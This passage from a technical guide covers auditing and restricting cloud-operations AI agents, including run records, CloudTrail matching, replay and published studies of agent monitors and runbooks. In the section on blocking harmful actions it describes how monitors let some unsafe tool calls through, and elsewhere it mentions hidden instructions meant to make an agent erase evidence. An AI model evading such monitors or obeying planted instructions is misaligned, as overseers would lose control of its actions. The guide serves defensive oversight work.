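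The policy kept its name. AWS's *Choose between managed policies and inline policies* explains that updates AWS makes to its own policies apply automatically to every role that uses them. A role with the June version therefore gained the wider permissions in August without the customer doing anything. Probably few customers were relying on the narrower list, because AWS didn't document the feature that uses the policy until 25 August. The agent also still needed an operator's approval for each change and refused deletions.

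The next revision could affect many more companies. Automatic updates are also more likely to widen permissions than to narrow them, because AWS may publish a separate policy when removing a permission could break something for existing customers. Revisions can also be frequent. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) found that the agent's read-access policy had reached its ninth version, which let the agent start database queries that had previously failed.

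A customer-written policy, as recommended earlier, avoids these surprises. IAM keeps up to five versions of it, so a team can undo a bad edit. A company can instead keep AWS's policy and add a permissions boundary, which limits what the role can do even if AWS changes the policy. In both cases, someone has to add permissions by hand when the agent needs a new operation, and may discover the need only during an outage.

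Neither method stops AWS from extending the agent's separate list of supported operations. A company can test for changes to that list by regularly asking the agent to do something it has previously refused, such as add a firewall rule, in a test account. If the agent asks for approval instead of refusing, the list has changed and the company should review the role again.

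## Auditing what the agent ran

Suppose a team prepares for its yearly test in September 2027 and can't find the disk with the test data. An agent deleted it ten months earlier using the deletion runbook. The snapshot still exists, but somebody has to find it and work out whether the same mistake affected other disks. The engineer who made the request may not remember it, so both tasks depend on the records the company saved at the time.

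### A complete run record

A run record is the stored account of one execution. The company's MCP server should create it before starting the runbook and complete it afterwards, so that a crash leaves an unfinished record instead of none. The table shows an invented record for that disk.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Which execution was this? | `7c2e41d0`, 17 November 2026, 14:00 to 14:41 |
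| Requester | Who or what asked for it? | m.keller@example.com, in a chat about ticket 2281 |
| Agent | Which software chose the runbook and the volume? | Clean-up agent 2.3, with its exact model version |
| Runbook | Which steps ran? | `delete_unused_volume`, version 3 |
| Parameters | What did the agent supply? | `volume_id`: `vol-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890` |
| Evidence | Why this volume? | Saved copies of the ticket, the labels and the log search |
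| Approval | Who allowed it? | Standing approval by the staging owner and a security engineer, valid to 1 January 2027 |
| Preconditions | What did the runbook find before it acted? | At 14:00 and 14:40: staging, no keep label, detached since 7 October |
| Changes | What did the run create or delete? | Created snapshot `snap-0f9e8d7c6b5a43210`; deleted the volume |
| Outcome | Did it work, and can someone undo it? | Succeeded; `restore_volume` works until 17 December 2027 |

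For scheduled runs, the requester field should name the schedule and the person responsible for it.

In the design by He and Yu, the signed certificate described earlier contains the information the system had before the action. After the action, the broker signs a second record that refers to the certificate and gives the time of the action, its outcome and a digest of the system's new state. Keeping the two separate makes it harder to rewrite the approval to suit the result. Certificates in the prototype averaged 3.4 KB, so 200 a month would need about 9 MB over 13 months. The saved evidence needs more space, but the evidence for a disk is mostly a few dates and labels.

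### The same deletion in CloudTrail

AWS's own log of the deletion contains much less. This shortened entry is invented, but follows the format of AWS's published examples:

```json
{ "eventTime": "2026-11-17T14:40:52Z",
  "eventSource": "ec2.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteVolume",
  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/staging-volume-deletion/Automation-7c2e41d0" },
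  "requestParameters": { "volumeId": "vol-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890" },
  "eventCategory": "Management" }
```

AWS says that CloudTrail events help answer "Who did what, where, and when?" In this entry, "who" is the runbook's execution role. The entry doesn't record the engineer, the approval, or the reason for choosing this volume. It also doesn't show that the volume had been detached for 41 days or that a snapshot exists.

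The entry may also be gone by the time anyone needs it. CloudTrail's free event history can't be altered, but it covers only 90 days, and the team didn't notice its loss for ten months. A company can keep entries longer by creating a trail, which copies them to a storage bucket. The first copy of management events is free apart from storage charges. The company should keep the trail's files and the run records for at least as long as the snapshots.

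### Finding the person behind the role

AWS's *Automation* lists easier auditing among the benefits of an execution role, because one central role makes the changes instead of many separate identities. This does make the changes easier to find, since a search for the role returns everything the runbook did. But it makes the requester harder to find, because the entries look the same whoever asked. An auditor has to connect several records:

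| Record | Identity it shows | Link to the other records |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | The engineer and the agent | Run identifier, volume identifier |
| Log entry for starting the runbook | The agent's role | Run identifier |
| Log entry for the snapshot | The execution role | Run identifier in the snapshot's label |
| Log entry for the deletion | The execution role | Volume identifier, session name |

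The session name is the last part of the `arn` in the log entry. In the invented entry it contains the run's identifier, but a team should do a test run to see what Systems Manager puts there. The snapshot's label is a useful second link because the runbook's author controls it. CloudTrail's files don't list entries in any particular order, so both links are more reliable than an entry's position in the file.

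When people make changes by hand, the session name can identify them. Tetelman (2024) describes a company whose employees can reach AWS only through Okta, a sign-in service that sets the session name to the employee's email address. That doesn't work for a runbook, because Systems Manager assumes the execution role on its own. If the server also uses one identity for every engineer, the engineer's name appears only in the run record.

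### Records of AWS's own agent

CloudTrail captures every API call to AWS's operations agent. According to AWS, an auditor can see what was requested, who requested it, when, and from which IP address. For changes the agent makes, AWS says every approval and action can be traced to the operator who approved it. Takayama reported that the agent refuses to delete resources, so these records would not explain the missing disk.

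In October 2026, AWS added a warning that CloudTrail records request fields that aren't part of the agent's API exactly as the caller sent them, without redaction. If an engineer's script adds a field containing a database password, anyone who can read the log can read the password. The company then has to change the password, because a trail may have delivered other copies of the log. Run records carry the same risk. If a runbook needs a password, the agent should pass the name of a stored secret, and the runbook should fetch the secret.

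### Logs and metrics from the AWS MCP Server

A company that lets agents use the AWS MCP Server gets a log entry for each authenticated tool call. AWS's sample entry includes the caller's identity, a session identifier and an exact copy of the call's parameters. If the user signed in through OAuth, a standard way of authorising an application, the calls also carry a sign-in identifier that an auditor can use to trace them to a person.

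An auditor could miss these entries for two reasons. CloudTrail drops the prefix from tool names, so a tool that the agent's software lists as `aws___retrieve_skill` appears as `retrieve_skill`. AWS's guide also says recent calls appear in the event history, but AWS describes that history as a record of management events, and the guide's sample entry belongs to the category "Data". A team should make a test call and check where it appears.

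Since March 2026, the server has also published free metrics to CloudWatch that count calls, successes, errors and throttled requests for each tool (AWS, 2026). AWS suggests an alarm if the success rate of API calls falls below 95%, and says that a jump in user errors often means a permission problem or incorrect parameters. It could also mean that an agent is trying operations it isn't allowed to perform.

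The metrics help people notice a change quickly, but they are too coarse to show what changed. The `call_aws` tool covers thousands of operations, so 200 successful calls could be 200 searches or 200 deletions. A company's own server can publish more informative counts, because each runbook has its own tool.

### Which audit services new customers can use

Amazon has closed several services that older guides recommend for this work.

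| Service | Use in an audit | Open to new customers? |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail event history and trails | Recording API requests | Yes |
| CloudWatch | Metrics, alarms and log searches | Yes |
| CloudTrail Lake | Searching stored events with SQL | No, since 31 May 2026 |
| Audit Manager | Reporting on compliance with security standards | No, since 30 April 2026 |
| Change Manager | Approving and tracking changes | No, since 7 November 2025 |

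A general notice from AWS (2026) gave 30 April as the closing date for CloudTrail Lake, but AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* gives 31 May and directs customers to CloudWatch. Existing customers can keep using all three closed services. A trail, CloudWatch and the company's own run records are enough to do the checks below for a new catalogue.

### Matching changes to run records

The most important check is to match every change made under an execution role to a run record. Suppose November's records list 188 deletions, but CloudTrail shows 190 under the deletion role, so two have no record. The server may have failed to save the records, or somebody may have used the role without going through the runbook. The team should suspend the runbook until it knows which.

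The audit should compare individual volumes, because totals can match even when one deletion has no record and one record has no deletion. A record without a matching log entry also needs investigation, because the run may have taken place in another account, the log may have a gap, or the record may be false.

The team should then look for changes outside the catalogue by searching for deletions under any other role. Deletions under engineers' names may be legitimate, but if there are 30 a month, the catalogue probably lacks a runbook people need. A successful deletion under the agent's own identity means the agent has a permission it shouldn't have. CloudTrail also records requests that AWS denies, so the team can see failed attempts. Calls that the company's own server rejects never reach AWS, so the server has to log those itself.

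### Sampling successful runs

Matching records shows that each deletion went through the runbook, but not that the disk was unused. The deletion in the example would pass every check, because the disk was in staging, had no keep label and had been detached for 41 days. Only the team that needed the disk could have told an auditor that the deletion was wrong, so the auditor has to take a random sample of successful deletions and ask the disks' owners whether they still needed them.

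If a proportion $p$ of deletions is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence:

$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

With no errors in 300 sampled runs, the limit is 0.99%. One error raises it to about 1.6%, and two to about 2.1%.

The company could check 25 of its 188 deletions each month, or 300 a year. An error rate just under 1% would still mean about 22 wrong deletions a year. Repairing them from snapshots would take 44 hours, which the company can accept. A single month's sample is much weaker evidence, because 25 checks would find no error 88% of the time even if 0.5% of deletions were wrong.

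The calculation assumes that the auditor gets a correct answer about every disk. If the owners of 60 of the 300 disks never reply, only 240 results remain and the limit rises to about 1.2%. Even that is optimistic, because the agent is probably most likely to make mistakes on disks whose owners have left. The auditor should count the 60 disks as unknown and examine some of their snapshots.

Changing the model also weakens the evidence. If the company replaced the model halfway through the year, only 150 of the results come from the new one, and its limit is about 2%. The run record needs to include the exact model version so that auditors can separate the results by model.

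### Measures to follow each month

Suppose the agent makes 220 deletion requests in November. The server rejects 20, the runbook blocks 12, and the other 188 succeed. The owner of one deleted disk later asks for it back.

| Measure | November | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected requests | 20 of 220 (9%) | The agent is inventing identifiers, or people want something the catalogue lacks |
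| Precondition failures | 12 of 200 (6%) | The agent is choosing worse targets, or a search or label has changed |
| Undo rate | 1 of 188 (0.5%) | The rule for unused disks is wrong |

If precondition failures drop from 6% to zero, the agent may have improved, or an edit may have disabled a check. Running the runbook on a volume that should fail will show whether the check still works.

The team should count each restored disk in the month it was deleted, so November's undo rate could still rise in September 2027. The rate doesn't include owners who lost a disk and never asked for it back.

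### The agent's own explanation

If an auditor asks the agent why it chose a volume, the language model composes an answer from the text it is given, with no separate record of the computation that led to the choice. If the conversation contains a good reason for the deletion, the model can cite that reason whether or not it affected the choice. He and Yu similarly consider a model's review of its own proposals vulnerable to hallucination and manipulation.

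An explanation the agent writes before the run is somewhat better evidence than one written afterward, because the agent can't adapt it to the outcome. It is still only a claim, so the auditor should compare it with the saved evidence. If the agent wrote that the owner had agreed to a deletion, the saved evidence should include the owner's reply.

AWS's operations agent keeps a journal of its investigations, which AWS says logs every reasoning step and action. The journal can preserve what the model wrote, but the model may have left out what actually influenced it, so AWS goes too far in saying that the journal gives complete transparency into the agent's decisions.

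The agent can't change a journal entry after recording it, so a hostile instruction hidden in a log or a label can't make it delete the evidence of what it did. In a runbook catalogue, the server should write the run record, with the agent's explanation in a field marked as the agent's text. The records belong in a separate account where neither the agent nor the execution roles can alter them. A compromised server could still write false records, so it should have no access to the trail that auditors check them against.

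### Replaying a decision

Replaying a decision means rerunning the same checks on the information available at the time. In the design by He and Yu, this requires the contract, the evidence digest, the risk score and autonomy level, the review path, the policy version and the revocation epoch. Nobody can reconstruct the evidence from its digest, so the company has to store the evidence itself too.

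For the missing disk, the auditor would load version 3 of the runbook's rule and give it the saved detachment date and labels and the original time of the run. The rule should accept the disk again. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or the runbook used something that nobody saved. He and Yu's prototype scored 100% for replay completeness, but the score measured whether the stored entries had the necessary structure, so it is weaker evidence that a replay would reach the same decision.

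Replay can also show how far a mistake has spread. After finding the error, the team might add a rule that protects any disk a server used in the same month of the previous year. It could then check every past deletion against the rule and contact the owners of disks the rule would have protected. This works only if the old records cover the previous year. The runbook needed only the last detachment date, so a team that saved nothing more would have to search its audit trail for earlier use.

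The agent's choice of the disk is harder to replay. The same model can answer differently on another attempt, and its provider may have withdrawn the version the agent used. Since November 2026, AWS has documented replays of its operations agent's investigations, including a page for comparing results. A team with its own agent can save the request and the tool results, then run them through the model 20 times. If the model picks the same wrong disk 18 times, the mistake is likely to recur, and the team should change the runbook's rule or the information the agent receives.

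## What experiments and deployments show about restricting an agent's actions

A company's own records can show how often its agent deletes the wrong disk only after this has happened, but published studies can help the company decide beforehand whether to restrict the agent. A restriction may stop harmful actions, but it may also lower the share of problems the agent solves, and the agent may still pick the wrong action or target from those that remain. For example, an agent that can only restart servers can't delete a database, but it also can't free space on a full disk, and it may restart the wrong server. A single success rate doesn't separate these effects.

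The evidence is thinnest for the kind of work runbooks do. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own. In most of the experiments, researchers inject a fault and check whether the agent repairs it. This makes a failed repair easy to see, but a wrongly deleted disk may cause no visible fault for months.

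### Blocking and undoing harmful actions

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tested software that holds each of an agent's tool calls until separate monitoring programs have judged it. In one example, an agent responding to an incident could make a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. An agent running Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, went through each of four scenarios once. It completed the repair when the approval was recent, but the monitor blocked the repair when approval was missing or too old. In the fourth scenario, the monitor allowed the repair but blocked a report that contained a secret.

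Ferrando states that these four runs are not a "statistical LLM study". They show that the block works, but they don't measure how often a model would attempt a repair without approval.

A larger test used scripted requests and no language model. Six of the 34 requests broke a rule, and all six went through when there was no monitor. One monitor checked approvals, checkpoints and whether a report was marked as secret, while another checked each report's text and destination. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe ones. Both monitors enforced rules written in advance, so neither would stop a request to delete the wrong disk if it had a fresh approval.

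Ferrando also tried using the approval for one incident to send a report about another. The monitor blocked this when it kept a separate history for each incident, but allowed it when the incident's label was missing. This supports tying each per-run approval to one volume. The proof that such checks prevent every unsafe effect assumes, among other things, that every effect passes through them. That assumption did not hold for the stray token in the PocketOS case.

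Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, took a different approach, letting the agent try a repair and undoing it if things got worse. Their system repairs applications that run on Kubernetes. It rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The agent runs up to 20 commands as one batch. The system then compares the severity of the fault before and after:

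$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$

Here $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the broken service commitments and $L$ the unhealthy servers, each with a weight. If $\mu$ has risen, the system undoes the whole batch. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Customers would still have experienced the worse fault before the undo.

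Chen and colleagues prove that severity, $\mu$, is never higher at the end of a batch than at the start if the undo restores the earlier state exactly and only one agent makes changes at a time. That guarantee is useful for repairs but not for clean-up. Deleting a detached disk sets off no alert and makes no server unhealthy, so $\mu$ stays the same and the system does not undo the deletion. Clean-up therefore still needs the snapshot from the deletion runbook.

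### The share of problems solved

An agent that can undo its actions can solve more problems. STRATUS, running on GPT-4o, fixed 9 of the 13 faults in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into test applications. The next best agent fixed 6. When Chen and colleagues turned off the undo step, each attempt started from whatever the last one had left behind. A failed repair often made the next one harder, and STRATUS fixed only 3 faults. With a single attempt per fault, it fixed 2.

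It also fixed 9 of 18 faults in a second benchmark, ITBench, but that result is weaker than it looks because in eight problems the agent cleared the injected fault by restarting the affected program. Real faults, such as a wrong setting, usually remain after a restart.

STRATUS's advantage was less consistent on a harder benchmark, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several of the researchers behind STRATUS. Each agent attempted each of 90 problems three times. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS fixed 78.5% and the general coding agent Claude Code fixed 75.6%. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fixed 61.1% and Claude Code fixed 76.3%. Both agents could run any Kubernetes commands they chose, so the comparison doesn't test limiting an agent to a catalogue of pre-approved actions.

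*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between several agents and restricts which commands they can run. An observer plans the investigation but can't run anything, a probe runs only read-only commands, and an executor makes changes using commands that match one of 47 permitted patterns. A fourth agent condenses the output for the observer.

| System | Model | AIOpsLab faults fixed, out of 13 |
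|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own agent | GPT-4o-mini | 1 |
| STRATUS | GPT-4o-mini | 3 |
| AOI | GPT-4o-mini | 7 |
| Benchmark's own agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 |

The table shows that a restricted agent can outperform less restricted ones on the same model. Yang and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms improve capability, but AOI also differs from the other agents in its memory, its condensed evidence and how it retries failed commands. They didn't test AOI without the whitelist, so the whitelist's effect on performance is unknown. They also didn't count harmful actions. The last row suggests that a stronger model can matter more than the system around it.

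AOI's results with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, also show why a company should check how a paper counts success. Over five rounds, the system fixed 6 of the 13 faults at least once, but only 3 in any one round and 2 in every round. The single-round result is the better guide for changes to a live system, because a company can't reset production and try again.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and broad tools more directly, though not on cloud faults. The same models attempted 729 tasks in three business systems, either with a fixed set of tools from a ready-made MCP server or with a terminal, where they wrote their own API requests. Across four models, the agents with fixed tools completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, and those with a terminal completed 73% to 79%.

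Most of that gap probably comes from missing tools. The server for ServiceNow offered 83 tools, yet agents using it completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks. The server for ERPNext, a system for managing a business's records, had only 7, but these could create, read, change and delete records of any type, which makes them closer to free-form access than to a runbook. The agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55.6% of the ERPNext tasks with those tools and 67.6% with a terminal.

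Bechard and colleagues used the servers unmodified and didn't write tools for the tasks. A company that builds its catalogue from its own tickets should lose less. They also scored any unfinished task as a failure. In one example, an agent had to order a tablet computer but had no ordering tool, so it filed a support ticket. An agent working from a runbook catalogue should often do the same.

### Choosing the right action and target

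An agent can fix a fault without understanding it. In the experiments by Clark and colleagues, agents that had diagnosed a fault wrongly still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent, the model and the disturbances. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, and others kept trying remedies until one worked. Agents that had diagnosed the fault correctly fixed it in 68% to 89% of cases. Trial and error is tolerable when the remedy is a restart, but an agent that chooses which disks to delete this way will delete some that people need.

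A list of permitted commands may also let the agent choose the target. In one AOI test, a missing storage setting prevented several databases from starting. The agent restored the setting, deleted the databases' stuck requests for storage and restarted the applications. Deleting the requests was safe because Kubernetes had not yet assigned disks to them. The same kind of command could have destroyed the data of a working database. A runbook could confirm that a request was still waiting for a disk before deleting it.

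In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose a remedy for a fault. They injected 11 kinds of fault into Train Ticket, a test application with 41 services, then applied each suitable remedy from a list of 12 and recorded the results. They then trained a decision program, which is not a language model, to pick a remedy, wait, do nothing or escalate to a person.

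The program scores each remedy for how widely it could spread damage, how hard it would be to reverse and how uncertain the prediction is, and rejects any remedy that exceeds the limit on even one score. In one example, the standard remedy for a network fault in the payment service was a restart that could corrupt payments in progress. The restart's irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55, so the program chose to drain the service's connections instead, and the fault cleared in 52 seconds.

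| Method | Incidents resolved | Wrong or harmful remedy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Usual remedy for each type of fault | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Trained decision program | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The program reduced wrong remedies by 39%, from 18.3% with the usual remedy to 11.2%, but it also acted much less often. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, as the study's definitions suggest, at least 17.6% of the remedies it carried out were wrong, close to the rate for the usual remedy. Most of the improvement would then come from leaving incidents to people. The 78.6% of incidents resolved includes those that people resolved after an escalation, so it doesn't measure how many the program resolved alone.

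Escalating more doesn't guarantee better choices. When Dai and colleagues adjusted several trained methods to escalate about 34% of decisions, their own method chose wrong remedies 11.4% of the time, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others. Their method's rate rose to 15.1% when they simulated wrong diagnoses by replacing the true cause with a random one in 30% of incidents.

The researchers acknowledge that the 12 remedies take no parameters. A runbook for deleting a disk leaves the agent to choose among many disks, and the study can't show how well it would choose. The study also counts a remedy as successful if the system's measurements recover within 60 seconds, which doesn't check whether a deleted disk was needed. Takayama's trial of AWS's directed actions did involve specific targets, but it covered only two repairs.

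### A deployment in a very large network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network equipment in production at a major cloud provider. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure Networking team. This system resembles a runbook catalogue more than the others in these studies do. The agents follow playbooks drawn from how engineers resolved earlier incidents, and act through separately approved tools with defined inputs. For each type of incident, the agents start under closer supervision and gain autonomy as their record improves. If failures rise, the system automatically reduces that autonomy.

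| Subject | What Malik reports | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved | Over 90% for well-understood failures | The number of incidents, and the share that are well understood |
| Unnecessary repairs | Under 5%, none visible to customers | How often a necessary repair was the wrong one |
| Rollbacks | A small percentage of attempts | The percentage |
| Speed | Minutes instead of hours | The times for each type of incident |

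The overall resolution rate depends on the missing figure, the share of incidents that are well-understood failures. A 90% success rate on those failures resolves 63% of all incidents if they make up 70% of the total, but only 9% if they make up 10%. The number of repairs matters too, because at 2,000 repairs a month, a 5% rate of unnecessary repairs would mean 100 of them.

Malik also reports no critical incidents and no action that affected more equipment than predicted. This suggests that bounded agents can work in production for several months. It doesn't show that the bounds prevented harm, because there are no figures for the same agents without bounds.

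### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare the same agent with free-form cloud access and with a fixed catalogue of runbooks, counting both harmful changes and solved problems.

| Study | Harmful actions | Share solved with and without the restriction | Choice within the permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando | Blocked in scripted tests | Not measured | Not measured |
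| Chen and colleagues | Undone if severity rises | Measured for undo only | Not measured separately |
| Yang and colleagues | Not counted | Whole system only | Not measured separately |
| Dai and colleagues | Counted with failed remedies | No test of free-form access | Measured for 12 remedies without parameters |
| Malik | None reported | No comparison | Unnecessary repairs only |
| Bechard and colleagues | Not reported | Measured with ready-made tools | Not measured separately |

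A research team could run the experiment with existing software. SREGym provides 90 faults and connects agents to its test systems through MCP, so the team could give agents a set of runbooks in place of the tool that runs any Kubernetes command.

1. Use the same model, instructions, faults and read-only tools in both conditions. Only the tools for making changes differ.
2. Have engineers write the runbooks from a list of past incidents, without seeing the test problems. Otherwise they could write one for each answer.
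3. Add clean-up tasks, including disks that look abandoned but that a later job needs.
4. Compare the whole system before and after each run, then run the later jobs. This finds harm that sets off no alarm.
5. Record every action and target the agent chooses, including those that a runbook refuses. A refused deletion is a wrong choice but causes no harm.
6. Count escalations separately from failures, and note whether each one was necessary.

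Harmful changes may be rare, so the experiment needs many runs. If they occur in 4% of runs with free-form access and 1% with runbooks, the team needs about 425 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running each of 90 problems five times in each condition gives 450 runs per condition, although repeated runs of one problem provide less information than runs of new problems.

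Suppose the results came out like this invented example:

| Outcome | Free-form access | Runbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without harm | 320 | 215 |
| Escalated without harm | 20 | 180 |
| Unsolved without harm | 92 | 51 |
| Harmful change | 18 | 4 |
| Total | 450 | 450 |

Free-form access solves far more problems, but runbooks cause 14 fewer harmful changes. Runbooks leave engineers 231 escalated or unsolved cases to finish, compared with 112 under free-form access. If each case takes an hour, runbooks add 119 hours of work, so they save time overall only if a harmful change takes more than 8.5 hours to repair on average. At the repair times assumed earlier, they would lose time if every harmful change were a deletion that staff could reverse in 2 hours, but would save a lot of time if each one destroyed data that took 400 hours to reconstruct.
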